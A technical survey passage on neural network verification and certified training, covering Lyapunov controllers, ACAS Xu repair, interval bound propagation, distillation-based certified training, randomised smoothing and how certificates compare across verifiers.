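The theoretical disadvantage of arbitrary counterexamples did not show up in the experiments. These compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with one that finds the worst, on networks including ones for digit recognition and aircraft control. The worst-case verifier more often needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and on these larger networks the quick verifier usually finished first. On the digit network, an attack was an order of magnitude faster than the quick verifier and could find larger violations. The proof of non-termination depends on an especially unhelpful sequence of counterexamples,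 which real verifiers may rarely produce.

The theory also made the loop unnecessary for linear regression. Only the corners matter, so Boetius and colleagues wrote down all the corner constraints in advance and solved the problem directly. On models that a database uses to look up records, this succeeded in 72% of cases under the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an earlier loop-based method.

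### Neural Lyapunov functions

Control engineering is one of the main uses of the loop. A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and chooses a force to apply. Engineers want proof that the system will settle at a target state x*, the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V provides the proof by giving each state an energy-like value, with three conditions:

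V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region

V decreases over time from every other state x in the region

If the set of states where V is below some threshold lies wholly inside the region, a system that starts in that set can't leave it, because leaving would require gaining energy. The system therefore keeps losing energy and approaches x*. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction. The verifier only has to check the conditions at each state, without following trajectories through time.

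Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller and a neural network for V together. Their loss, averaged over sampled states, was

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes and the equilibrium is at 0. The controller started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that treats the system as linear near the equilibrium. To find counterexamples they used dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution. If dReal reports no counterexample, none exists. If it reports one, the state may only come within a small tolerance of violating the conditions, but a spurious counterexample merely becomes an extra sample. They also excluded a tiny ball around the equilibrium, where numerical error causes trouble.

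On four systems, the resulting regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. In every case, training took at least 13 times as long as the search for counterexamples. The pendulum needed 430 training iterations, and a two-link balancing robot needed 4,000. For the robot and a hovering fan, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions at the end to keep dReal from running into numerical problems, so those two proofs are for a slightly weaker specification than the original.

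Abate and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem, in which the controller is already fixed and the system is polynomial. Their networks square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, which makes V a polynomial too. The solver Z3 can decide polynomial conditions exactly, so there are no spurious counterexamples and no excluded ball. In one example, they proved stability within a circle of radius 100 after three rounds and two counterexamples. Across four test systems, they reached radii of 100 to 1,000 in at most 33 seconds, whereas the method of Chang and colleagues reached a radius of 1 and timed out on larger ones. They varied the network design on one system, where wider networks helped with large regions. At a radius of 500, a network with one hidden layer of 2 neurons timed out, while one with 50 took 12 seconds. A second hidden layer did not help, and every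 network that had one timed out at a radius of 200 or more.

Mandal and colleagues took on a harder task, in which a simulated spacecraft must dock with another without breaking a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. They trained the initial controllers with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. One controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in 100% of 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5%. Proving that a controller docks safely needs a certificate, a function V that combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier. V must be low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the spacecraft docks. If V meets these conditions, the spacecraft will dock without entering an unsafe state.

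They trained small networks for the controller and V, and used Marabou, a complete verifier, to find counterexamples. With a limit of 12 hours per run, the plain loop succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target along each axis. Fixing V's value in advance at the goal and unsafe states extended this to 3 metres. A chain of controllers then reached 11 metres in about 5.7 hours. Each controller only has to bring the spacecraft to a state from which the next one has been proven to work. The loop scaled because they divided the task into pieces that the verifier could handle.

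### Repairing a collision-avoidance system

The loop can also repair a network that has already been trained. The usual test is ACAS Xu, the prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each and replace lookup tables of several gigabytes. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The system advises the instruction with the lowest score.

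*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) states one of the ten specifications in physical units. When the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the network must never give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which marks the worst choice. These networks are now easier to verify. Checks once took from seconds to days, and some did not finish, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

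Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 34 networks that each violated at least one specification, which gave 36 repair problems in all. SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with a general optimisation method, retrains with the penalty described above, and turns to a verifier once the search finds nothing more. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the loop resumes. They compared it with three other tools, using the same verifier for the final check and a limit of three hours:

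| Tool | How it changes the network | Repaired | Median agreement with the original | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | retrains with penalties | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | sends faulty inputs to altered copies | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | adds the specification to the loss | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | has a verifier choose new weights | 0 | – | 10,832 s |

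The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so agreement means the share of random inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. It shows how much of the original advice the repair preserved, but not whether that advice was good. nRepair fixed one more network than SpecRepair but changed the advice on about an eighth of the inputs. It also makes networks larger, and *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), which introduced nRepair, reports that they ended up 2 to 20 times their original size.

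Repair reduced accuracy more for image networks. On an MNIST network with 97.8% accuracy, SpecRepair made the network robust around a single image in all 100 attempts, and median accuracy fell to 96.0%. Repairing the network for ten images at once lowered the median to 93.1%. With 25 images, three of four attempts succeeded, with a median accuracy of 93.5%. nRepair reduced accuracy less, to 97.3%, but succeeded on only 84 of the single images and none of the groups.

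On CIFAR-10, SpecRepair succeeded in 88 of 100 cases. Median accuracy after repair was 69.6%, whereas Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give the original network's accuracy as 58.6%. Retraining probably continued the network's ordinary training as well as repairing it, so these figures don't isolate the repair's effect on accuracy.

Engineers can also work around a network's errors instead of retraining it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid for ACAS networks that divides the inputs into boxes and checks the network on each. Where the check cannot confirm that the network matches the original lookup table, the system stores the table's entries and uses them instead. The combined system then matches the table everywhere, without a retraining loop that might never end. This requires a trusted table, which image classifiers do not have.

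### Whole regions and sampled images

In repairing either ACAS Xu or an image classifier, the verifier checks a box of inputs, but the two boxes represent different things. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes properties of small neighbourhoods around data points from properties that must hold for any input, and gives ACAS Xu as the best illustration of the second kind. The ACAS Xu box contains every situation that the specification describes. Likewise, the region checked for a Lyapunov function contains every state that the guarantee covers.

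When the loop finishes on such a region, the verifier has proved that the condition holds for every input in it, including those the network never trained on. In ordinary machine learning, good results on the training samples may not carry over to new ones, but here the proof covers both. It doesn't matter whether the network memorised counterexamples, because the verifier would have found any violation that remained. This guarantee depends on the verifier being sound, and it does not show that the region or the condition was well chosen.

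The same proof guarantees much less for an image classifier, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of the repaired images. A new image will almost certainly lie outside all of them, so the network's robustness around it depends on generalisation, as with adversarial training. Memorising is now a real danger, because a network could become provably robust around the repaired images while remaining fragile around others. Researchers therefore have to measure robustness on test images not used in training.

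### Adding bounds to the loop

Verifying a whole region takes a lot of computation, so many control researchers no longer use a complete verifier to find counterexamples during training. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for example, uses PGD to avoid the heavy computation that SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming require. A verifier is then needed only for the final proof, but that proof can still take hours.

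Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that the loop itself contributes to this. It reduces violations at individual points, but the verifier works with bounds over boxes, and the training does nothing to tighten those bounds. The network may have no counterexamples left and still be slow to verify, like the toy network whose two ReLU terms cancel. They cite a controller that an earlier team trained on counterexamples for the 2D quadrotor, a simplified drone. Verifying the version that receives only partial measurements of the drone's state took 8.9 hours.

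Their method, CT-BaB, trains on boxes instead of points. It starts by cutting the region into a grid of boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation in each. The loss for a box is

max(0, bound + margin) + λ · max(0, worst violation found by PGD + margin)

where λ sets the weight of the PGD term. PGD helps to remove most counterexamples early, so that training can concentrate on tightening the bounds. After each pass through the data, the method cuts every box that still lacks a proof in half, choosing the dimension that gives the lowest loss. This is branch and bound carried out during training, and it puts the most detail where the bounds are loosest. For the drone with partial measurements, the number of boxes grew from about 44,000 to 20 million.

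The loss also needs a term that rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, training could make V high almost everywhere. The verifier's proof of the specification would then be correct, but it would cover only the few states where V is below the threshold.

When training ends, α,β-CROWN verifies the result, starting from the boxes that training has already produced. Shi and colleagues compared this with the earlier counterexample-based method:

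| System | Verification, counterexamples only | Verification, CT-BaB | CT-BaB without the saved boxes | Growth in region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12.4 s | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking, small torque | 34 s | 3.6 s | 17.2 s | 1.3 times |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 144 s | 16 times |
| 2D quadrotor, partial measurements | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | over 12 hours | 164 times |

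The fourth column separates two sources of the speed-up, the new networks and the saved boxes. On the first three systems, the new networks were faster to verify even from scratch, although their proofs covered more states. On the hardest system, verification from scratch did not finish within 12 hours, so the elevenfold gain there depended on the saved boxes. The larger region probably accounts for some of that difficulty. A 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, including some of the same authors, reports a smaller speed-up on a 2D quadrotor, where a network from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

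The regions of attraction are a small part of the space the method searches. Dividing the reported volumes by the volume of the search box gives about 1% for the drone with full state and 0.1% with partial measurements. In eight dimensions, though, a box with 0.1% of the volume is a little over 40% as wide in every direction. Training often takes longer than with counterexamples alone, but on the hardest system the total time, including verification, was the lowest of the methods compared.

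The main limit is the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues tested systems with at most eight inputs, and they expect that verification may fail on systems with many more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Certified training for images therefore usually covers only a small neighbourhood of each training image and has to rely on bounds that are loose enough to compute quickly.

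## How does certified training work, and how much robustness does it prove?

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss around each training image, or a mix of that bound and the loss from an attack. The best networks from 2026 are provably robust on about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255 and about 36% at ε = 8/255. An older method using a special kind of network reaches 40% at ε = 8/255. All of these networks are much less accurate on unaltered images than adversarially trained networks.

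### Interval bounds, layer by layer

IBP starts with a box around the image, in which each pixel ranges from ε below its value to ε above it, and then computes a box for each layer in turn. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each neuron's range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width. An affine layer computes weighted sums Wz + b. It changes the centres and radii to

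μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The signs of the weights disappear from the second line because IBP has to allow each input to move in whichever direction does the most harm. The ReLU is simpler. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to both limits:

lower limit ← max(0, lower limit)

upper limit ← max(0, upper limit)

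Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is within 0.1 of 0.5 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0.3. The centre of its range is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the radius is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The sum lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2. This range is exact for the neuron on its own. The bounds become loose at the next layer, because IBP treats neurons with shared inputs as if they varied independently, as it did with the two cancelling ReLUs in the earlier example.

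### From bounds to a loss

At the last layer, IBP has a range for the score of every class. Gowal and colleagues combine the least favourable ends into a set of worst-case scores ẑ:

ẑ_y = the lower limit for the correct class y

ẑ_j = the upper limit for each other class j

Perhaps no single perturbation produces all of these scores at once, but none can do worse. If ẑ_y is still the highest, IBP has proved the network robust around that image. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

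ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(z_j − z_y))

It rises with the wrong scores and falls with the right one, so ℓ(ẑ, y) is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. It is the IBP version of the upper bound L_ver. Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and this bound, with a weight κ between 0 and 1:

κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bound by merging the final layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. Suppose the correct class scores h and its rival scores h − 1, where h lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the two scores separately allows a correct score as low as 0 and a rival score as high as 1, for a margin of −1. Bounding the difference directly gives the true margin, which is always 1. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, merging cut the median error rate that IBP could guarantee from 30.1% to 26.2%. On a large network it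 made little difference.

IBP takes about as much computation as running the network two more times. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD.

### Why the radius grows during training

Training with IBP fails if it starts at the full radius. The rule r′ = |W| r uses the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels and the ranges can grow rapidly through an untrained network. If every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, each layer multiplies the radius by 100 × 0.1 = 10, apart from whatever the ReLUs cut off, so six layers can widen the range up to a million times. The effects of real changes to the image would mostly cancel out in such sums.

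When the bounds are that wide, training can lower the loss fastest by shrinking the weights until the image barely affects the network's output. Gowal and colleagues found that none of their MNIST networks could train at ε = 0.4 unless the radius was increased gradually. Without that increase, the best network reached 11.35% accuracy, exactly the share of ones in the test set, so it had probably learned to classify every image as a one.

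The remedy is to begin with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the actual scores and the loss is the ordinary one. The radius then rises slowly to its target, so that the bounds never become too loose to train on. Gowal and colleagues lower κ from 1 to 0.5 or 0 over the same period. The increase can take up much of the training. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) raised the radius over 80 of 160 passes through the data, starting from weights scaled to keep the IBP bounds small.

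The final training radius is often larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius 10% larger than the test radius, and their best MNIST network at a test radius of ε = 0.3 was trained with ε = 0.4.

### The first certificates

The earliest certified training methods used tighter bounds than IBP. Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST they proved that no perturbation up to ε = 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%.

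Wong and Kolter, also in 2018, used a linear relaxation that extends to deeper networks. Finding the smallest margin under this relaxation requires solving a linear program, which would take far too long to do for every image at every training step. They instead used the dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the original. A good feasible solution can be computed layer by layer without a solver, and training can then follow the gradient of the resulting bound.

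The method still required a lot of computation, because it also needs linear bounds for the neurons in every hidden layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, say that linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower. Even with a later shortcut that estimates the bounds from random projections, Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per pass on the small MNIST network, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it produced a network with 28.7% clean accuracy and 21.8% certified accuracy.

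Gowal and colleagues then showed that the much looser IBP bounds gave better networks in most settings. At the same radius, they reported 49.5% clean accuracy and 32.0% certified accuracy. The network adapts during training until the simple bounds are fairly tight, and IBP required little enough computation to use on larger networks. Looser bounds are also easier to optimise.

According to a footnote in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, Gowal's team told them that the training run behind that certified result had also included a PGD adversarial loss, and that certified accuracy was only 27.1% without it. The added loss seemed minor at the time, but later methods made combining bounds with attacks their main idea.

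### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues kept IBP but improved the start of training. Their method, CROWN-IBP, computes bounds in two passes. The forward pass uses IBP to find a range for every hidden neuron. The backward pass uses CROWN, the relaxation that the verifier α,β-CROWN later built on, to compute linear bounds on the margins from those ranges.

Most of the cost of full CROWN comes from running a backward pass for every hidden neuron. CROWN-IBP needs one only for each class, so with ten classes the backward pass costs about ten times as much as an ordinary run of the network. The training loss then uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on the margin:

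(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. In most settings, β, the weight on the tighter bound, falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises. Training therefore relies on the tighter bound early on, when IBP is loosest, and ends as ordinary IBP training.

With the same network and no ordinary loss in the training objective, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from IBP's 28.8% to 33.1% at ε = 8/255, and from 44.8% to 54.0% at ε = 2/255. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training for ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, both methods finish with the same objective, so the gain comes from where training starts and the path it takes. Better initial weights later gave plain IBP much of the same benefit, and retuned versions of IBP now score higher than CROWN-IBP at both radii.

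### SABR and MTL-IBP

All the losses described so far are based on a sound bound, except the one with the added PGD term. SABR and MTL-IBP drop the sound bound during training to improve accuracy.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole region. For each image x, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run an attack to find a harmful point x_adv within ε of x.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
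3. Move x_adv just far enough towards x that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original region.
4. Compute the IBP loss on that box.

A smaller box gives much tighter bounds, and the attack places it where the network is likely to be weakest. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, λ was 0.7 at ε = 8/255 but only 0.01 at ε = 2/255, where IBP covered just 1% of each pixel's perturbation range.

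MTL-IBP, from earlier work by De Palma and others, leaves the region alone and takes a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − α) · ℓ(f(x_adv), y) + α · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 gives IBP training. De Palma used α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255 and α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255. Even a small α can matter, because the IBP loss may be far larger than the adversarial loss. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins before computing the loss instead of averaging the losses.

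Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's may miss a counterexample that lies outside its small box. For MTL-IBP, suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.2, the true worst case is 1.5 and the IBP bound is 50. With α = 0.004, the training loss is about 0.4, well below the worst case. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the recent losses as unsound approximations for this reason.

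After training, a complete verifier produces the proofs without using any information about how the network was trained. De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per test image. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the verifier finishes with a proof. Training with an unsound loss can therefore waste effort on a network that the verifier fails to certify, but it can't make a certificate false.

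This division of labour also explains why so little IBP can be enough. Branch and bound can remove some of the looseness later, so training only needs to tighten the bounds enough for the search to finish in time. If α is too small, the search no longer finishes in time. When Melis and colleagues lowered α for their own method on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

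### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The methods with the best results in 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. It is accurate and resists attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about it. The student's loss includes IBP bounds so that the student learns similar behavior in a form a verifier can handle.

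De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, meaning the values just before the last layer. It takes the teacher's features t on the unaltered image and adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

β · sum over i of max{ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², (bᵢ − tᵢ)² }

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the ends of an interval for the student's feature i. The interval shrinks to the feature's value at the attacked image when α = 0 and widens to the full IBP range when α = 1. The penalty therefore pulls the whole interval towards the teacher's value.

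Averaged over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist reached 81.6% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy, compared with 79.8% and 63.5% for CC-IBP alone. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, CC-Dist gained 2.6 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.2 in certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the difference in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

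AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' predicted probabilities instead:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α · ℓ(ẑ, y)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. The IBP term doesn't use the teacher.

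Melis and colleagues suggest this helps because it gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 9% to "dog", the KL term is smallest when the student's scores for the two differ by log(10), about 2.3. Ordinary adversarial training rewards increasing the difference without limit, which could make its objective harder to combine with tight bounds, though the experiments do not test this explanation directly.

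The student needs to train on attacked images to become robust. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained a student to match its teacher on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images reached 41.6%.

### How much robustness the best networks prove

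The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The figures for the older methods come from De Palma's survey of published results, which includes later reruns, and they often differ from those in the original papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1% / 56.2% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 54.0% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 28.4% / 22.1% |
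| SABR | 79.9% / 63.3% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 38.7% / 25.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

At the two smaller radii, mixing bounds with attacks gave much higher clean and certified accuracy than IBP. At ε = 8/255, it has mostly improved clean accuracy, and the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is less than one percentage point above that of well-tuned IBP.

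SortNet does better at that radius because it uses a different kind of network, a 1-Lipschitz one, in which no output can change by more than ε if no pixel does. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 2ε, so a larger gap is itself a proof of robustness. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

The ranking of the two 2026 methods is less certain than it looks in the table. AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy in every column and CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy, but the certified gaps are at most half a point. In De Palma's six runs at ε = 8/255, the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's certified accuracy was plus or minus half a point. When Melis and colleagues retrained both methods with the same teacher and settings, CC-Dist fell to 59.8% at ε = 2/255, which left AD-CERT 5.4 points ahead. They acknowledge that further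 tuning of CC-Dist, including its teacher, might close some of that gap.

Certified accuracy is a minimum, and accuracy under attack is a maximum, so together they enclose the true robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues report both for their students and teachers:

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
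| | student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The students' true robust accuracy is known to within about three points, and to within one point at ε = 8/255. For the teachers, the true figure could in principle lie anywhere below the AutoAttack figure. The zeros are rough, since they mean only that the verifier proved robustness on none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested 500 images and certified 17.4% of them for a similar TinyImageNet teacher, but at most 1.2% for both CIFAR-10 teachers.

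The long record of attacks on adversarially trained networks nevertheless suggests that most of their measured robustness is real. If so, the teachers are both more robust and more accurate than the students, and certified training has gained certainty but lost some actual robustness. The best adversarially trained networks are even further ahead. The top CIFAR-10 model on *RobustBench* keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, about twice the best certified figure, although it is not the small seven-layer network used in these certified training studies.

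### The price in clean accuracy

Some of the lost accuracy comes from robustness itself. A network can recognise a faint edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can change that difference by 16/255, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to erase many faint edges. Any robust network has to rely less on such details, however it is trained.

The rest is accuracy lost in making robustness provable. Comparing a student with its teacher gives an estimate of this loss, since both have the same design. The student is 20 points less accurate on unaltered images at ε = 8/255, and 9 points less accurate at ε = 2/255. IBP's rule for the radius probably explains the loss. Every weight adds to |W|, even if its effect would cancel out later, so training can tighten the bounds only by giving up weights that might have been useful. Gowal and colleagues found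 that the image filters in IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. They recommend larger networks to compensate.

Certified training loses more clean accuracy at larger radii because the ranges start wider, so training needs a heavier weight on the bounds. Researchers can also adjust the weight to trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse. With CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues obtained 46.0% clean and 33.1% certified accuracy when they left out the ordinary loss, and 54.5% and 30.5% when they lowered that loss's weight κ from 1 to 0.5 during training. It is therefore hard to judge a method by its certified accuracy without also knowing its clean accuracy.

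### Randomised smoothing

Bounds computed layer by layer become looser as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids these bounds by certifying a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Take any classifier f, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f gives most often across all such noisy copies. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

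R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice p_B is usually set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula follows from asking how much a shift of the image can change the vote. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the sets of images that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this shift is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

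Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). No other classifier with the same p_A can do worse, so the guarantee holds whatever f looks like inside.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. A small first sample picks the likely top class. A second sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies, gives a lower confidence limit for p_A, which the formula uses in place of p_A. If the limit is below one half, the method abstains. At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, the chance of a false certificate for a given image is at most 0.1%, whereas a sound verifier's proof carries no such risk. For σ = 0.25 and a limit of 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

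The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it can certify networks of any design and size, including ones far too large for useful IBP bounds. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. In De Palma's experiments on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the highest average certified accuracy was 14.1% at ε = 1/255.

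However, these two results concern different perturbations. A change of ε to each of d pixel values has Euclidean length ε√d, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image covers an L-infinity change of about a third of one brightness level (0.33/255). On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius that large, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. De Palma accordingly describes smoothing as most effective for Euclidean perturbations.

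The certificate also applies only to the vote, and the network f may still be fragile on its own. The smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each answer. But training can raise the certified radius only by changing the network's outputs, whereas shrinking c in the earlier toy network was enough to improve the IBP bound.

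## Does a network trained for one verifier hold up under another?

A sound proof stays valid whatever other verifiers return. If one sound verifier proves that a network is robust around an image and another returns "unknown", the network is robust there and the second verifier was too weak to prove it. Disagreements between verifiers still show how closely training has fitted a network to one kind of proof.

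A complete verifier with enough time will confirm every IBP certificate. A different relaxation may confirm almost none of them, even if it is usually tighter than IBP. What the network lost by being trained to be provable is more important.

### IBP-trained networks under linear relaxations

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, tested this on small four-layer networks trained with IBP. It computed certified accuracy with IBP, with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation:

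| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 92.6% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.3% | 34.7% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 83.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 41.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 26.7% | 17.3% | 8.6% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network is known to be robust on at least 89.3% of the test images, so more than half of the test set consists of images on which the network is robust but CROWN fails to prove it.

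A linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than IBP on some networks and looser bounds on others. Take relu(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a small positive weight w. The output is never below 1, and IBP proves this because it uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, choosing the slope that leaves the smaller area between its upper and lower lines. Here that slope is 1, so the lower line is x + w, which falls to w − 1 at x = −1. For w = 0.1, CROWN's lower bound on the output is therefore 0.1 instead of 1. Wong and Kolter's lower line also drops below zero.

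A verifier that could choose the slope freely would pick a flat line and recover the bound of 1. A verifier could also compute both bounds and keep the tighter one, which is always sound. Much of the loss in the table therefore comes from the fixed rules of two particular verifiers. But nothing in the IBP training loss keeps linear bounds tight.

### Certificates that work only on their own networks

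The problem is not specific to IBP. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, compared three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. They had trained the first with their own earlier certificate, which bounds the network's gradient. Wong and Kolter had trained the second with their linear relaxation, and the third came from PGD training. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method certified, with accuracy under PGD for comparison:

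| Check | Gradient-certificate network | Linear-relaxation network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Gradient certificate | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Linear relaxation | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 80% | 80% | 82% |

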